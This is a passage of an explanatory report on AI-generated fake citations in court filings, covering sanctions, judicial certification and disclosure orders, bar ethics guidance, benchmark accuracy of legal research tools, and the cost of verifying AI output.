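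An assistant can answer the first two questions in minutes, and two competent assistants will nearly always agree. The third takes longer and requires legal knowledge, because the reviewer has to work out what the court decided, whether the relevant passage was necessary to the result, and whether the facts were similar. Competent lawyers can disagree about all of these points, so it is harder to tell when a reviewer has missed an error. The reviewer should also consult a citator, an index that shows whether later courts have followed or overruled a decision.

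A July 2026 order of the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* records that the opposing side had identified fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, the cited cases were real. A tool that checked only whether the cases existed would have passed both versions of the brief.

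Specialist legal software has reduced this problem but not eliminated it. Kevins cites a 2024 Stanford test in which a Lexis AI product hallucinated on 17% of questions and a Westlaw product on 33%. The products have changed since, so those rates are out of date. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) warns that research systems that look up documents before answering can still hallucinate, and cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit.

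According to Social Science Space, wholly invented cases were the most common error in Charlotin's data up to December 2025, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. That ranking partly reflects which errors courts can easily detect. If better models now invent fewer cases, more of the remaining errors will be ones that only a careful reader can find. These errors will also be rarer, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

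### Whether sanctions deter

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, which he considered enough to deter the two lawyers involved and others. Newspapers around the world covered the case, but more than two years later Kevins still described a "proliferation" of similar cases.

The heaviest penalties have grown. In *Couvrette*, the court ended the clients' lawsuit, and in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California federal court ordered lawyers to pay $31,100 in fees. After the court noticed two fake cases in their brief, those lawyers removed them, told the court they had checked the rest, and filed a revised brief that still contained fake cases. But light penalties remain common. Kevins fined two lawyers $1,000 each in January 2026, and a Connecticut court fined one $500 in November 2025 after a prompt admission.

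Sanctions differ partly because of how lawyers behave after they are caught. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, another Oregon case described by WSBA, a firm that had cited two fake cases promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court. By contrast, Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who told a court he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that AI had produced the errors. The department's investigators found he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. The size of a fine is therefore a poor measure of how seriously a judge takes the original failure to check.

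#### Why a threat may not work

The threat of sanctions can only influence lawyers who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz said he "just never thought" ChatGPT could have made up the cases, although the judge doubted parts of his account. That excuse is much less believable in 2026. The lawyer in *Leiske* certainly knew about the risk, but he had delegated the checking to other people. A larger fine might have made him ask them what they had done.

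The chance of getting caught matters as well as the size of the fine. Suppose looking up the citations in a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time, and skipping the check carries a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $100, so a lawyer who considered nothing else would skip the check. Courts would have to raise the fine above $15,000 or the chance of a fine above 6% to change that. In practice, publicity and the loss of clients may cost a lawyer more than the check or the fine. Judges sometimes add to the publicity deliberately, as when the *Johnson v. Dunn* court ordered three lawyers to give its decision to clients, opponents and judges in their other cases.

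Resources matter too. In a study of 114 American cases by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, solo practices made up half of the 129 firms involved, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers made up another 39.5%. Small firms may have no second lawyer to review a brief and may lack access to expensive databases, as Schwartz's firm did. But the study does not give error rates by firm size. Small firms might file more of the relevant documents, or large firms might be better at correcting mistakes before a judge writes about them.

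#### What judges and researchers make of the trend

Judges have sounded increasingly exasperated. *'Almost At A Loss For Words'* (Perez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an Ohio federal judge called repeated false citations by two lawyers the worst violation of Rule 11 in his 46 years on the bench. Another judge, Kevins, had to hold a hearing and compare dozens of earlier cases, but she still thought education was the best way to prevent such conduct. She recommended AI courses to the lawyers before her without ordering them to attend.

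Charlotin is calmer, telling Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He largely credits better AI models and tools for the 2026 decline. In late 2025, when he was logging five or six cases a day, he had already told Ochsner in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that AI was on balance good for the legal profession.

The fall is more impressive because lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents also have more reason to look for fake citations now that courts award fees to those who find them. If the error rate had stayed the same, the count should have risen with more use and more detection.

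Sanctions might still have contributed. If fear of punishment were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. But lawyers' share of the American cases barely changed, from about 40% in early June, according to UNC Law Library, to 39% in October. These figures are cumulative, so a recent change might not show up in them. Better software would also help both groups.

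A more direct test would be to sample filings at random, including those nobody had complained about, and look up every citation to find the error rate. Researchers could compare lawyers with self-represented litigants, and repeat the test each year to see whether the rate fell after courts in one area began imposing heavier penalties.

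## Court orders requiring lawyers to disclose or certify AI use

Judges impose sanctions only after a lawyer has filed something false. Some judges try to get lawyers to check AI output before filing by issuing a standing order, which applies to all their cases or to one class of them. Many of these orders require a certification, a signed statement to the court that somebody has done a required check.

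### Judge Starr's certificate

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued the first widely reported order of this kind on 30 May 2023, five days after Steven Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had produced the fake cases in *Mata*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, lawyers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a human being had checked any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Print reporters are bound volumes of court decisions. Starr warned that he would strike filings from lawyers who did not provide a certificate.

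Starr gave two reasons for the order. The first was that AI tools "make stuff up—even quotes and citations", as he wrote in the order, quoted by Legal Dive. The second was that they may be biased, since lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices but the people who program the software do not. He did not object to all legal uses of AI, and suggested that it could help lawyers anticipate a judge's questions.

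The order specified what independent evidence lawyers had to check AI output against, which most review duties do not. A lawyer who asked the chatbot whether its cases were real, as Schwartz did, would not have complied.

Starr later changed the certificate. In the version in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024), the lawyer certifies either that AI will not draft any filing in the case or that a human being will check whatever it drafts. One certificate covers the whole case, which saves paperwork. But because it is a promise about future filings, it cannot show that anyone checked a particular brief.

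Other Texas judges adopted similar rules. In an April survey of court orders, Yeary (2026) quotes one from Judge Olvera of the Southern District of Texas that is almost identical to Starr's. Starr's district has since adopted a court-wide local rule requiring lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page.

### Disclosure, certification, prohibition and reminders

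A disclosure order requires filers to tell the court that they used AI. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reports that Judge Leslie Kobayashi's order in Hawaii covers lawyers and people representing themselves, who "must disclose in the document that AI was used". Disclosure helps the judge identify filings that may need a closer look, but does not by itself make anyone check them. Most of the early orders therefore also required filers to certify that the AI-generated content was accurate.

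Certification orders differ in who must sign and how often. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If AI drafted any of the language, they must certify that it was "personally reviewed by the filer or another human for accuracy" and that every citation refers to a real authority. The passage does not specify which sources the reviewer should use.

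Few courts prohibit AI outright. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* lists an order from the federal court for western North Carolina that requires lawyers to certify that "no artificial intelligence was employed" in researching a document. The order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, although AI products from both companies gave hallucinated answers in the 2024 Stanford test.

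Other orders remind lawyers of duties they already have. An April 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas tells filers that they are "responsible for the contents thereof" under Rule 11. It also goes beyond a reminder by threatening sanctions for violating its own AI provisions. Many orders combine types in this way.

In 2023 the bankruptcy court for northern Texas issued an order that adopted much of Starr's wording but also let filers check AI-drafted language by "other reliable means". In September 2025 the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, which hears bankruptcy appeals from several western states, issued a general order, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025). It warns that AI platforms have returned false information when people used them in place of legal databases.

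### The spread of the rules

In February 2024, Law360 counted 23 standing orders on AI from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges, or roughly 32 people. The numbers have grown a great deal since. In June 2026, the law firm tracker Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* listed:

| Label in the tracker | Entries |
|---|---|
| Suggests cautious use of AI | 357 |
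| Requires disclosure, verification or both | 145 |
| Prohibits use of AI | 5 |

The tracker includes court decisions as well as rules, so its counts cover more than standing orders. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that more than 300 federal and state judges required some form of disclosure. Both sources can be right because one local rule may bind every judge in a court.

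State courts have begun to replace this patchwork with statewide rules. Florida's Supreme Court issued one in 2026 (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a pleading states that they have verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. In June, Connecticut's judges required filers to independently verify citations, authorities and evidence generated by AI. Filers who don't could lose their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Pennsylvania was considering a verification rule in November, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

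In guidance issued in October 2026, New York's courts told lawyers that they need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). The documentation could be more useful to a judge than a disclosure because it can show what the lawyer compared the citation with.

The most important federal change is a rule from the Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified the authorities and quotations in filings that use AI. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that if they break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine them and make them pay some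 of the other side's legal fees. A waiver or dismissal may do the most harm to a client who had no way of knowing that the lawyer had skipped the check.

No other federal appeals court had adopted such a rule. The Tenth Circuit's clerk told Reuters that lawyers already had a duty to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that had not been checked. The Ukrainian site InternetUA relays the interview in *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

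In 2025 a federal advisory committee approved a proposed rule that would subject AI-generated evidence to a reliability test, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025). The proposed rule would not require anyone to check the citations in a brief.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate before the Tenth Circuit did. Its November 2023 draft, whose wording the Volokh Conspiracy reproduced, gave filers a choice like Starr's. They would certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document, or that all generated text, including citations and legal analysis, had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". If the certificate contained a material misrepresentation, the court could strike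 the document and sanction whoever signed it.

The Fifth Circuit's official file (2024) lists 17 comments on the rule. Most of those that reporters described were hostile to it. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reports that more than a dozen lawyers raised concerns that the rule was unnecessary or ambiguous, or would discourage useful applications of AI. A federal judge from Texas also opposed it.

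Gary Sasso, a lawyer at Carlton Fields, thought the proposal was too weak. In an email that a colleague sent to the court, he called it "almost worse than no policy at all". He objected that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief, then ask a first-year associate to confirm that the cases existed and that the brief described them accurately. The objection is serious because checking the cited cases will not reveal a better case that the software left out, or a better argument that an experienced lawyer would have made.

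In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit announced that it would not adopt a special rule "at this time". Its short statement, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, mentions the comments without answering them individually. The court tells lawyers to check their filings "as the rules already require" and warns that "I used AI" will not excuse a sanctionable offence.

The statement appears to contain a citation error. In the copy hosted by a criminal defence lawyers' association, the rule cited for lawyers' duties is Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals. The court may have meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which concerns conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar. People also make citation errors, and a certificate that applies only to AI-generated text would not have required anyone to check this citation.

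### Whether Rule 11 is enough

Under Rule 11, a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry, so critics doubt that a separate AI certificate adds anything. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that Judge Castel sanctioned the *Mata* lawyers without an AI rule. It also cites a Colorado lawyer whom a disciplinary judge suspended in 2023 for filing fictitious citations from ChatGPT. In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt an AI rule a "wise choice". The two disciplinary cases show that existing rules let courts punish lawyers after they file fictitious citations, whereas certificates are meant to prevent such filings.

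Definitions are another difficulty. The Eastern District of Texas order covers any computer tool that has learned from a large database and is "capable of generating new content" in response to a prompt or query. Taken literally, this definition includes a search engine that writes a summary above its results. A lawyer who glanced at the summary before opening the cases might reasonably be unsure whether to mention it.

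The rules are also inconsistent. One order quoted in LMICK's *State and Federal Court Orders Regarding AI Usage* requires a separate declaration, the Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page, and Wang requires a certificate even when nobody used AI. New York requires no disclosure. A firm with cases in all four places needs four procedures, although the useful step, looking up the citations, is the same in each. According to Law360's tracker, Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, withdrew his order because he considered it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

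Defenders of these orders reply that a general duty does not help when people don't know they are breaking it. A plain warning might have prompted Schwartz to check his cases in a law library in 2023, though few lawyers still need that warning. The argument is stronger for people representing themselves, who may never have read Rule 11 but will see a certificate they have to sign.

A certificate can also make it easier to prove bad faith, which the judge in *Mata* had to find before imposing sanctions. A lawyer who falsely certified that someone had looked up every case would find it hard to claim an innocent oversight.

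A more basic flaw in the choice that Starr and the Fifth Circuit offered is that a filer who certifies that no AI was used does not have to certify that anyone checked the filing. If the junior lawyer in *Cassata* really did copy her fake citations from another brief, she could honestly have signed the "no AI" option and filed the same document.

The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit avoided this problem in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 decision about briefs with more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations. The court did not decide whether AI had produced them. According to ComplexDiscovery, it held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation in a filing, however it was generated, and fined two lawyers $15,000 each. Florida's rule also covers all legal authorities, but it mentions AI, which provides the warning that defenders want. This seems the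 best approach, since it makes the definition of AI almost irrelevant.

### England and Wales

In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister in a housing dispute cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes its warning that AI use needs "an appropriate degree of oversight". The court listed its powers, from public criticism and costs orders to proceedings for contempt of court, and referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical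 measures, which the court would ask about in future cases. This requirement puts some responsibility on the people who set a lawyer's workload and provide the research tools.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on whether new rules were needed. Its interim report came out on 17 February 2026, according to the Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The final report followed in October with 15 recommendations.

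Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the Council did not recommend that lawyers declare their use of AI in statements of case or written arguments, or that they identify their tools. Lawyers would remain responsible for the accuracy of those documents under their existing duties. A new practice direction, which supplements the court rules, would bring together the courts' expectations on verification and explain the sanctions.

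The proposals for evidence are stricter. Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to disclose when AI had done this in their reports, with enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the working group as saying the witness declaration is meant to ensure that witnesses give evidence "in their own words".

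The different treatment makes sense because anyone can verify a citation by opening the case, but if AI has reworded a witness's recollection, the court may have no independent source to compare it with.

It is still unclear which uses of AI would require a declaration. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), said that tools for tasks such as transcription and spell-checking would not need one. But Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported that lawyers said even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" a witness's evidence. The working group also wanted guidance for people without lawyers, who were outside its remit, to be considered urgently.

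### Judges who use AI

Judges also rely on other people to draft and check documents. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals's decision in a New Jersey securities case misquoted precedents. Judge Henry Wingate's temporary order against a Mississippi law on diversity programmes named the wrong parties and misquoted the law.

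Both explained themselves that October in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that he had failed to put the draft through its final checks.

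Neals replaced his unwritten ban on AI with a written one. Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and had staff print out the cited cases and attach them to the final version. Wingate's procedure probably offers better protection. A ban works only if the judge's staff obey it, which Neals's intern had not done. An invented case would have no printout, which is easy to notice whether or not anyone admitted using AI. Someone still has to read the printouts to find a misquotation.

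Many judges appear to use AI. ComplexDiscovery describes a survey by Northwestern University researchers, who contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Almost half (45.5%) said their court administration had not provided AI training. Fewer than a quarter of the judges replied, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so.

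In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance that advises judges and staff to verify AI-generated content independently and cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. ComplexDiscovery overlooks this guidance when it says that no court had addressed what verification duties apply to a judge's own use of AI. Individual courts may set their own policies. Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* quotes an interviewee who found "incredibly high variability" in the tools and training that judges receive.

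The judiciary of England and Wales revised its guidance for judges in October 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Civil Justice Council consults on new rules governing the use of AI*. The guidance warns that AI is a poor way to find new information that judges cannot verify independently.

Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and they do not file certificates about their own rulings. Appeals can correct their mistakes, but in both 2025 cases lawyers who read the rulings reported the errors. A party without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that a judge had misquoted a precedent.

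### Whether certificates change behaviour

Research on honesty pledges is somewhat relevant to certification requirements. An influential 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, reported that people cheated less if they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same authors and others failed to replicate the result. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after outside researchers found evidence of fabricated data in its experiment with car insurance customers.

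Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Janis Zickfeld and colleagues had 21,506 people play a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten oaths improved compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. The wording of a certificate could therefore matter a good deal.

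But the players knew their true income and had to decide whether to lie about it. A lawyer who files a fabricated citation often believes it is real, so a pledge of honesty won't prevent the mistake. To do that, the certificate has to make the lawyer take a new step, such as opening each cited case. Lawyers who sign the same certificate on every filing may also stop reading it, much as users of coding agents approve routine requests by reflex.

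Since December 2023, a local rule in the Eastern District of Texas has required lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content, but some have still filed fake citations. In November 2024, a judge there fined a lawyer $2,000 in *Gauthier v. Goodyear* for a brief with non-existent cases and invented quotations. The court announced a tighter rule in October 2025 after more unverified filings, according to JD Supra. No one can count the fake citations that the first rule prevented.

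Recorded cases fell worldwide during 2026, which Charlotin attributes to better models and greater awareness of hallucinations, Henderson reports. Court orders and publicity about sanctions may both have raised that awareness, so the fall does not settle the question either.

Sampling filings at random could test whether sanctions deter, and it would work even better for testing certification orders. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and often only some of a court's judges have a certification order, so researchers could compare filings made with and without one. If 1% of filings contained a fabricated citation without an order and 0.5% with one, a study would need about 4,700 filings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

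## Bar guidance on how much a lawyer must check

Court orders on AI cover only what lawyers file. Lawyers also use AI to summarise contracts, draft advice and search documents that no judge will see, and that work falls mainly under the rules of professional conduct. Each American state has its own binding rules, most of them close to the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and a state can discipline a lawyer only under its own rules.

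### Opinion 512, duty by duty

Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the "capabilities and limitations" of each tool they use. They don't have to become experts, and may rely on other people's expertise. How much they must check "will necessarily depend on" the generative AI tool and the specific task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and found the summaries accurate, they do not necessarily have to read all the rest. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has good reason to rely on it.

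The opinion is stricter about candour to the court. Before filing anything, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including misleading arguments and failures to mention controlling authority (decisions the court must follow).

AI tools that learn from what users type could reveal one client's information to somebody else. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering that information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. This also limits how lawyers can check their work, because pasting a confidential draft into a second chatbot to look for errors could disclose it too.

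Under the opinion, a firm's managers should set clear policies on AI use. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that colleagues and staff follow the professional rules.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for hours worked. If the lawyer spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool to draft a document, the lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft. Lawyers usually may not charge clients for learning to use AI in general.

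In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers lack the evidence they need to check AI output in proportion to the risk. They would have to know how often a given tool fails at a given task, which nobody has measured for most legal work. A firm can run its own tests, but these tend to be small and unshared, and the results can go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Legal aid organisations are supposed to track their own error rates, but they have little money for testing.

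### Stricter and looser state guidance

California may reject the ABA's flexible approach. At the California Supreme Court's request, a State Bar committee proposed changes to the state's conduct rules in March 2026. According to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), a new comment on competence would state that a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. Read literally, the comment would not allow lawyers to check only a sample of outputs.

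The proposed wording could be read less literally. California's comments guide the interpretation of a rule but are not themselves grounds for discipline, and Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the proposed comments only spell out existing duties. A lawyer could therefore contend that a well-designed sample is a form of verification, although the words "any output" make this hard to argue.

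A separate amendment, on candour, would require lawyers to verify "the accuracy and existence of cited authorities"; Pfefferkorn (2026) quotes it in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*. The amendments were still proposals in October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI and missing legal authority. The State Bar has already replaced its 2023 practical guidance on AI. State Bar of California staff wrote that the 2026 version also covers AI agents.

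In New York, the City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 advises lawyers to supplement AI-generated research with their own. A lawyer who searches independently may find a case the AI left out, which checking the output alone might miss. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, contain a separate guideline on diligence and verification. Williams examined the committee's guidelines before that approval and found that they acknowledged a lack of independent studies but still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security".

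| Guidance | Supervising partner | Associate | Firm's written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Train people and make reasonable efforts to ensure they comply | Check according to the tool and task; review everything before filing | Set out the permitted uses of AI |
| California's proposals | Supervise AI use by lawyers and other staff | Verify any output used for a client | Would have to require checks on all such output |
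| New York's bar guidance | Supervise AI chatbots more closely where ethical problems are likelier | Do some research without AI | Include vetting of tools |

Associates generally cannot excuse a breach by saying that a partner told them to skip a check. The model rules protect them only if they followed the partner's reasonable answer to an arguable question. New York, unlike most states, applies its conduct rules to law firms as well as individual lawyers, so a firm there can be responsible for poor supervision.

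A written policy does not ensure that anyone checks the AI's output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task needed. This view may be too generous to the lawyer, since any reasonable amount of verification would have included looking up the citations.

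### How often legal research tools are wrong

If the amount of checking depends on the tool, lawyers need to know how accurate the tool is. For the 2024 Stanford test reported in *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis and Westlaw products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. One Lexis answer relied on a real Supreme Court abortion precedent that the Court had overruled in 2022.

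Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to test tools that compare laws across all 50 states.

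| Test | Product | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis+ AI | 65% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% |
| Vals AI | Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage | 78–81% |
| Vals AI | ChatGPT | 80% |
| Afane and colleagues | Lexis+ AI's survey tool | 64% |
| Afane and colleagues | Westlaw's survey tool | 58% |

The questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend. On the unemployment questions, always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Lexis's survey tool found only 29% of the laws it should have found, so a lawyer using it would mainly need to look for missing laws. Westlaw's found 91%, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a lawyer using it would mainly need to read the laws it cited.

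Some of the apparent errors in that test may have been mistakes in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled. When Afane and colleagues rechecked the answers of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop, they found laws that the government lawyers had missed. After this correction, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so those may be too low.

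In the Vals test, the lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products scored 74% to 78%. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten question types, and may have lost marks on the others for shorter answers. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was fabricated or attached to the wrong case name fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these rates may not apply to current tools.

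### Two hundred contracts and a brief

Suppose a lawyer's client wants to buy a company with 200 supply contracts and needs to know which ones let the supplier leave if the company changes hands. An AI tool reports that 40 have such a clause, quoting each one, and that the other 160 do not. The lawyer also has an AI-drafted brief for a separate case, with ten citations.

The lawyer should check all 40 quoted clauses against the contracts, which takes 80 minutes at two minutes each. The 160 negative answers are much harder to check, because the lawyer has to read a whole contract to confirm it has no such clause. At 20 minutes each, reading all 160 contracts would take more than 53 hours. Williams draws the same distinction between errors of commission, which are visible in the output, and errors of omission, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the work.

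Opinion 512 appears to allow sampling here. The lawyer could pick some of the 160 contracts at random and read them before looking at the AI's answers. The table shows how many clauses the AI could still have missed if the lawyer found no missed clauses in the sample.

| Contracts read, out of 160 | Time needed | Missed clauses that a clean sample cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 hours | Up to 13 |
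| 60 | 20 hours | Up to 6 |
| 100 | 33 hours | Up to 3 |
| 160 | 53 hours | None, if the lawyer reads perfectly |

Whether six missed clauses would be acceptable depends on the contracts. The lawyer should read in full any contract whose loss would seriously damage the business, and should extend the sample if it reveals even one missed clause. The opinion also requires lawyers to consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to buy a company. The lawyer should then tell the client how many contracts no one has read.

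Sampling from the 160 contracts also avoids part of Williams's objection, because the lawyer is testing the current version of the tool on the client's own documents. An old test on another client's leases would be much weaker evidence.

The lawyer should check all ten citations in the brief. If each had a 6.57% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others, about half of all ten-citation briefs would contain at least one fake. At 1.23%, 12% would. If one of the ten is fake, a lawyer who checks three at random has a 30% chance of finding it. A client might accept a few missed clauses in 200 contracts, but judges do not accept any invented cases.

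*Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) recommends opening the original source for every cited case, checking quotations and facts against the record, and documenting a supervisor's sign-off. The lawyer must also search for controlling cases the brief omits. For a brief that cites ten cases, checking the citations alone would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at 20 minutes per case.

#### What the client pays for

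If the lawyer spent two hours setting up the contract search and read a sample of 60, the work would take 23 hours and 20 minutes, not counting any extra contracts. Reading all 200 without AI would have taken 66 hours and 40 minutes. The lawyer may bill for the time worked, but not for the 43 hours and 20 minutes saved. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that New York's bar association has told lawyers the same and has also said they cannot bill for learning a new AI tool.

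For the brief, the lawyer may charge for instructing the tool, checking the citations, doing further research and editing. Under Opinion 512, an AI tool built into the firm's ordinary software is normally overhead, like a word processor. A firm that pays an outside vendor for each use can generally charge the client the actual cost if it disclosed this in advance.

### The verification-value paradox

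California's proposed comment, read literally, would require the lawyer to check all 160 negative answers. The contract work would then take 56 hours and 40 minutes, and the saving would shrink from more than 43 hours to 10.

Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, thinks this is a general problem with using AI in legal practice. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that any gain in efficiency creates a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. This is because AI systems cannot tell whether a statement is true and do not show how they reached it, while lawyers have strict duties of honesty and must stand by everything they produce. A shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025), calls the paradox a hypothesis and adds that mistakes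 become more damaging as lawyers trust AI more.

Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and drew on more obscure cases, which are harder to verify, so a lower error rate may not reduce the total work of checking. Cheaper drafting could also lead people to file more documents.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer's reply, objects that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. It also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch, and criticises Yuvaraj for having no data on how long lawyers take. The objection is partly right, because a careful lawyer who wrote the brief without AI would still have read the ten cases, so using AI doesn't add most of those 3 hours and 20 minutes.

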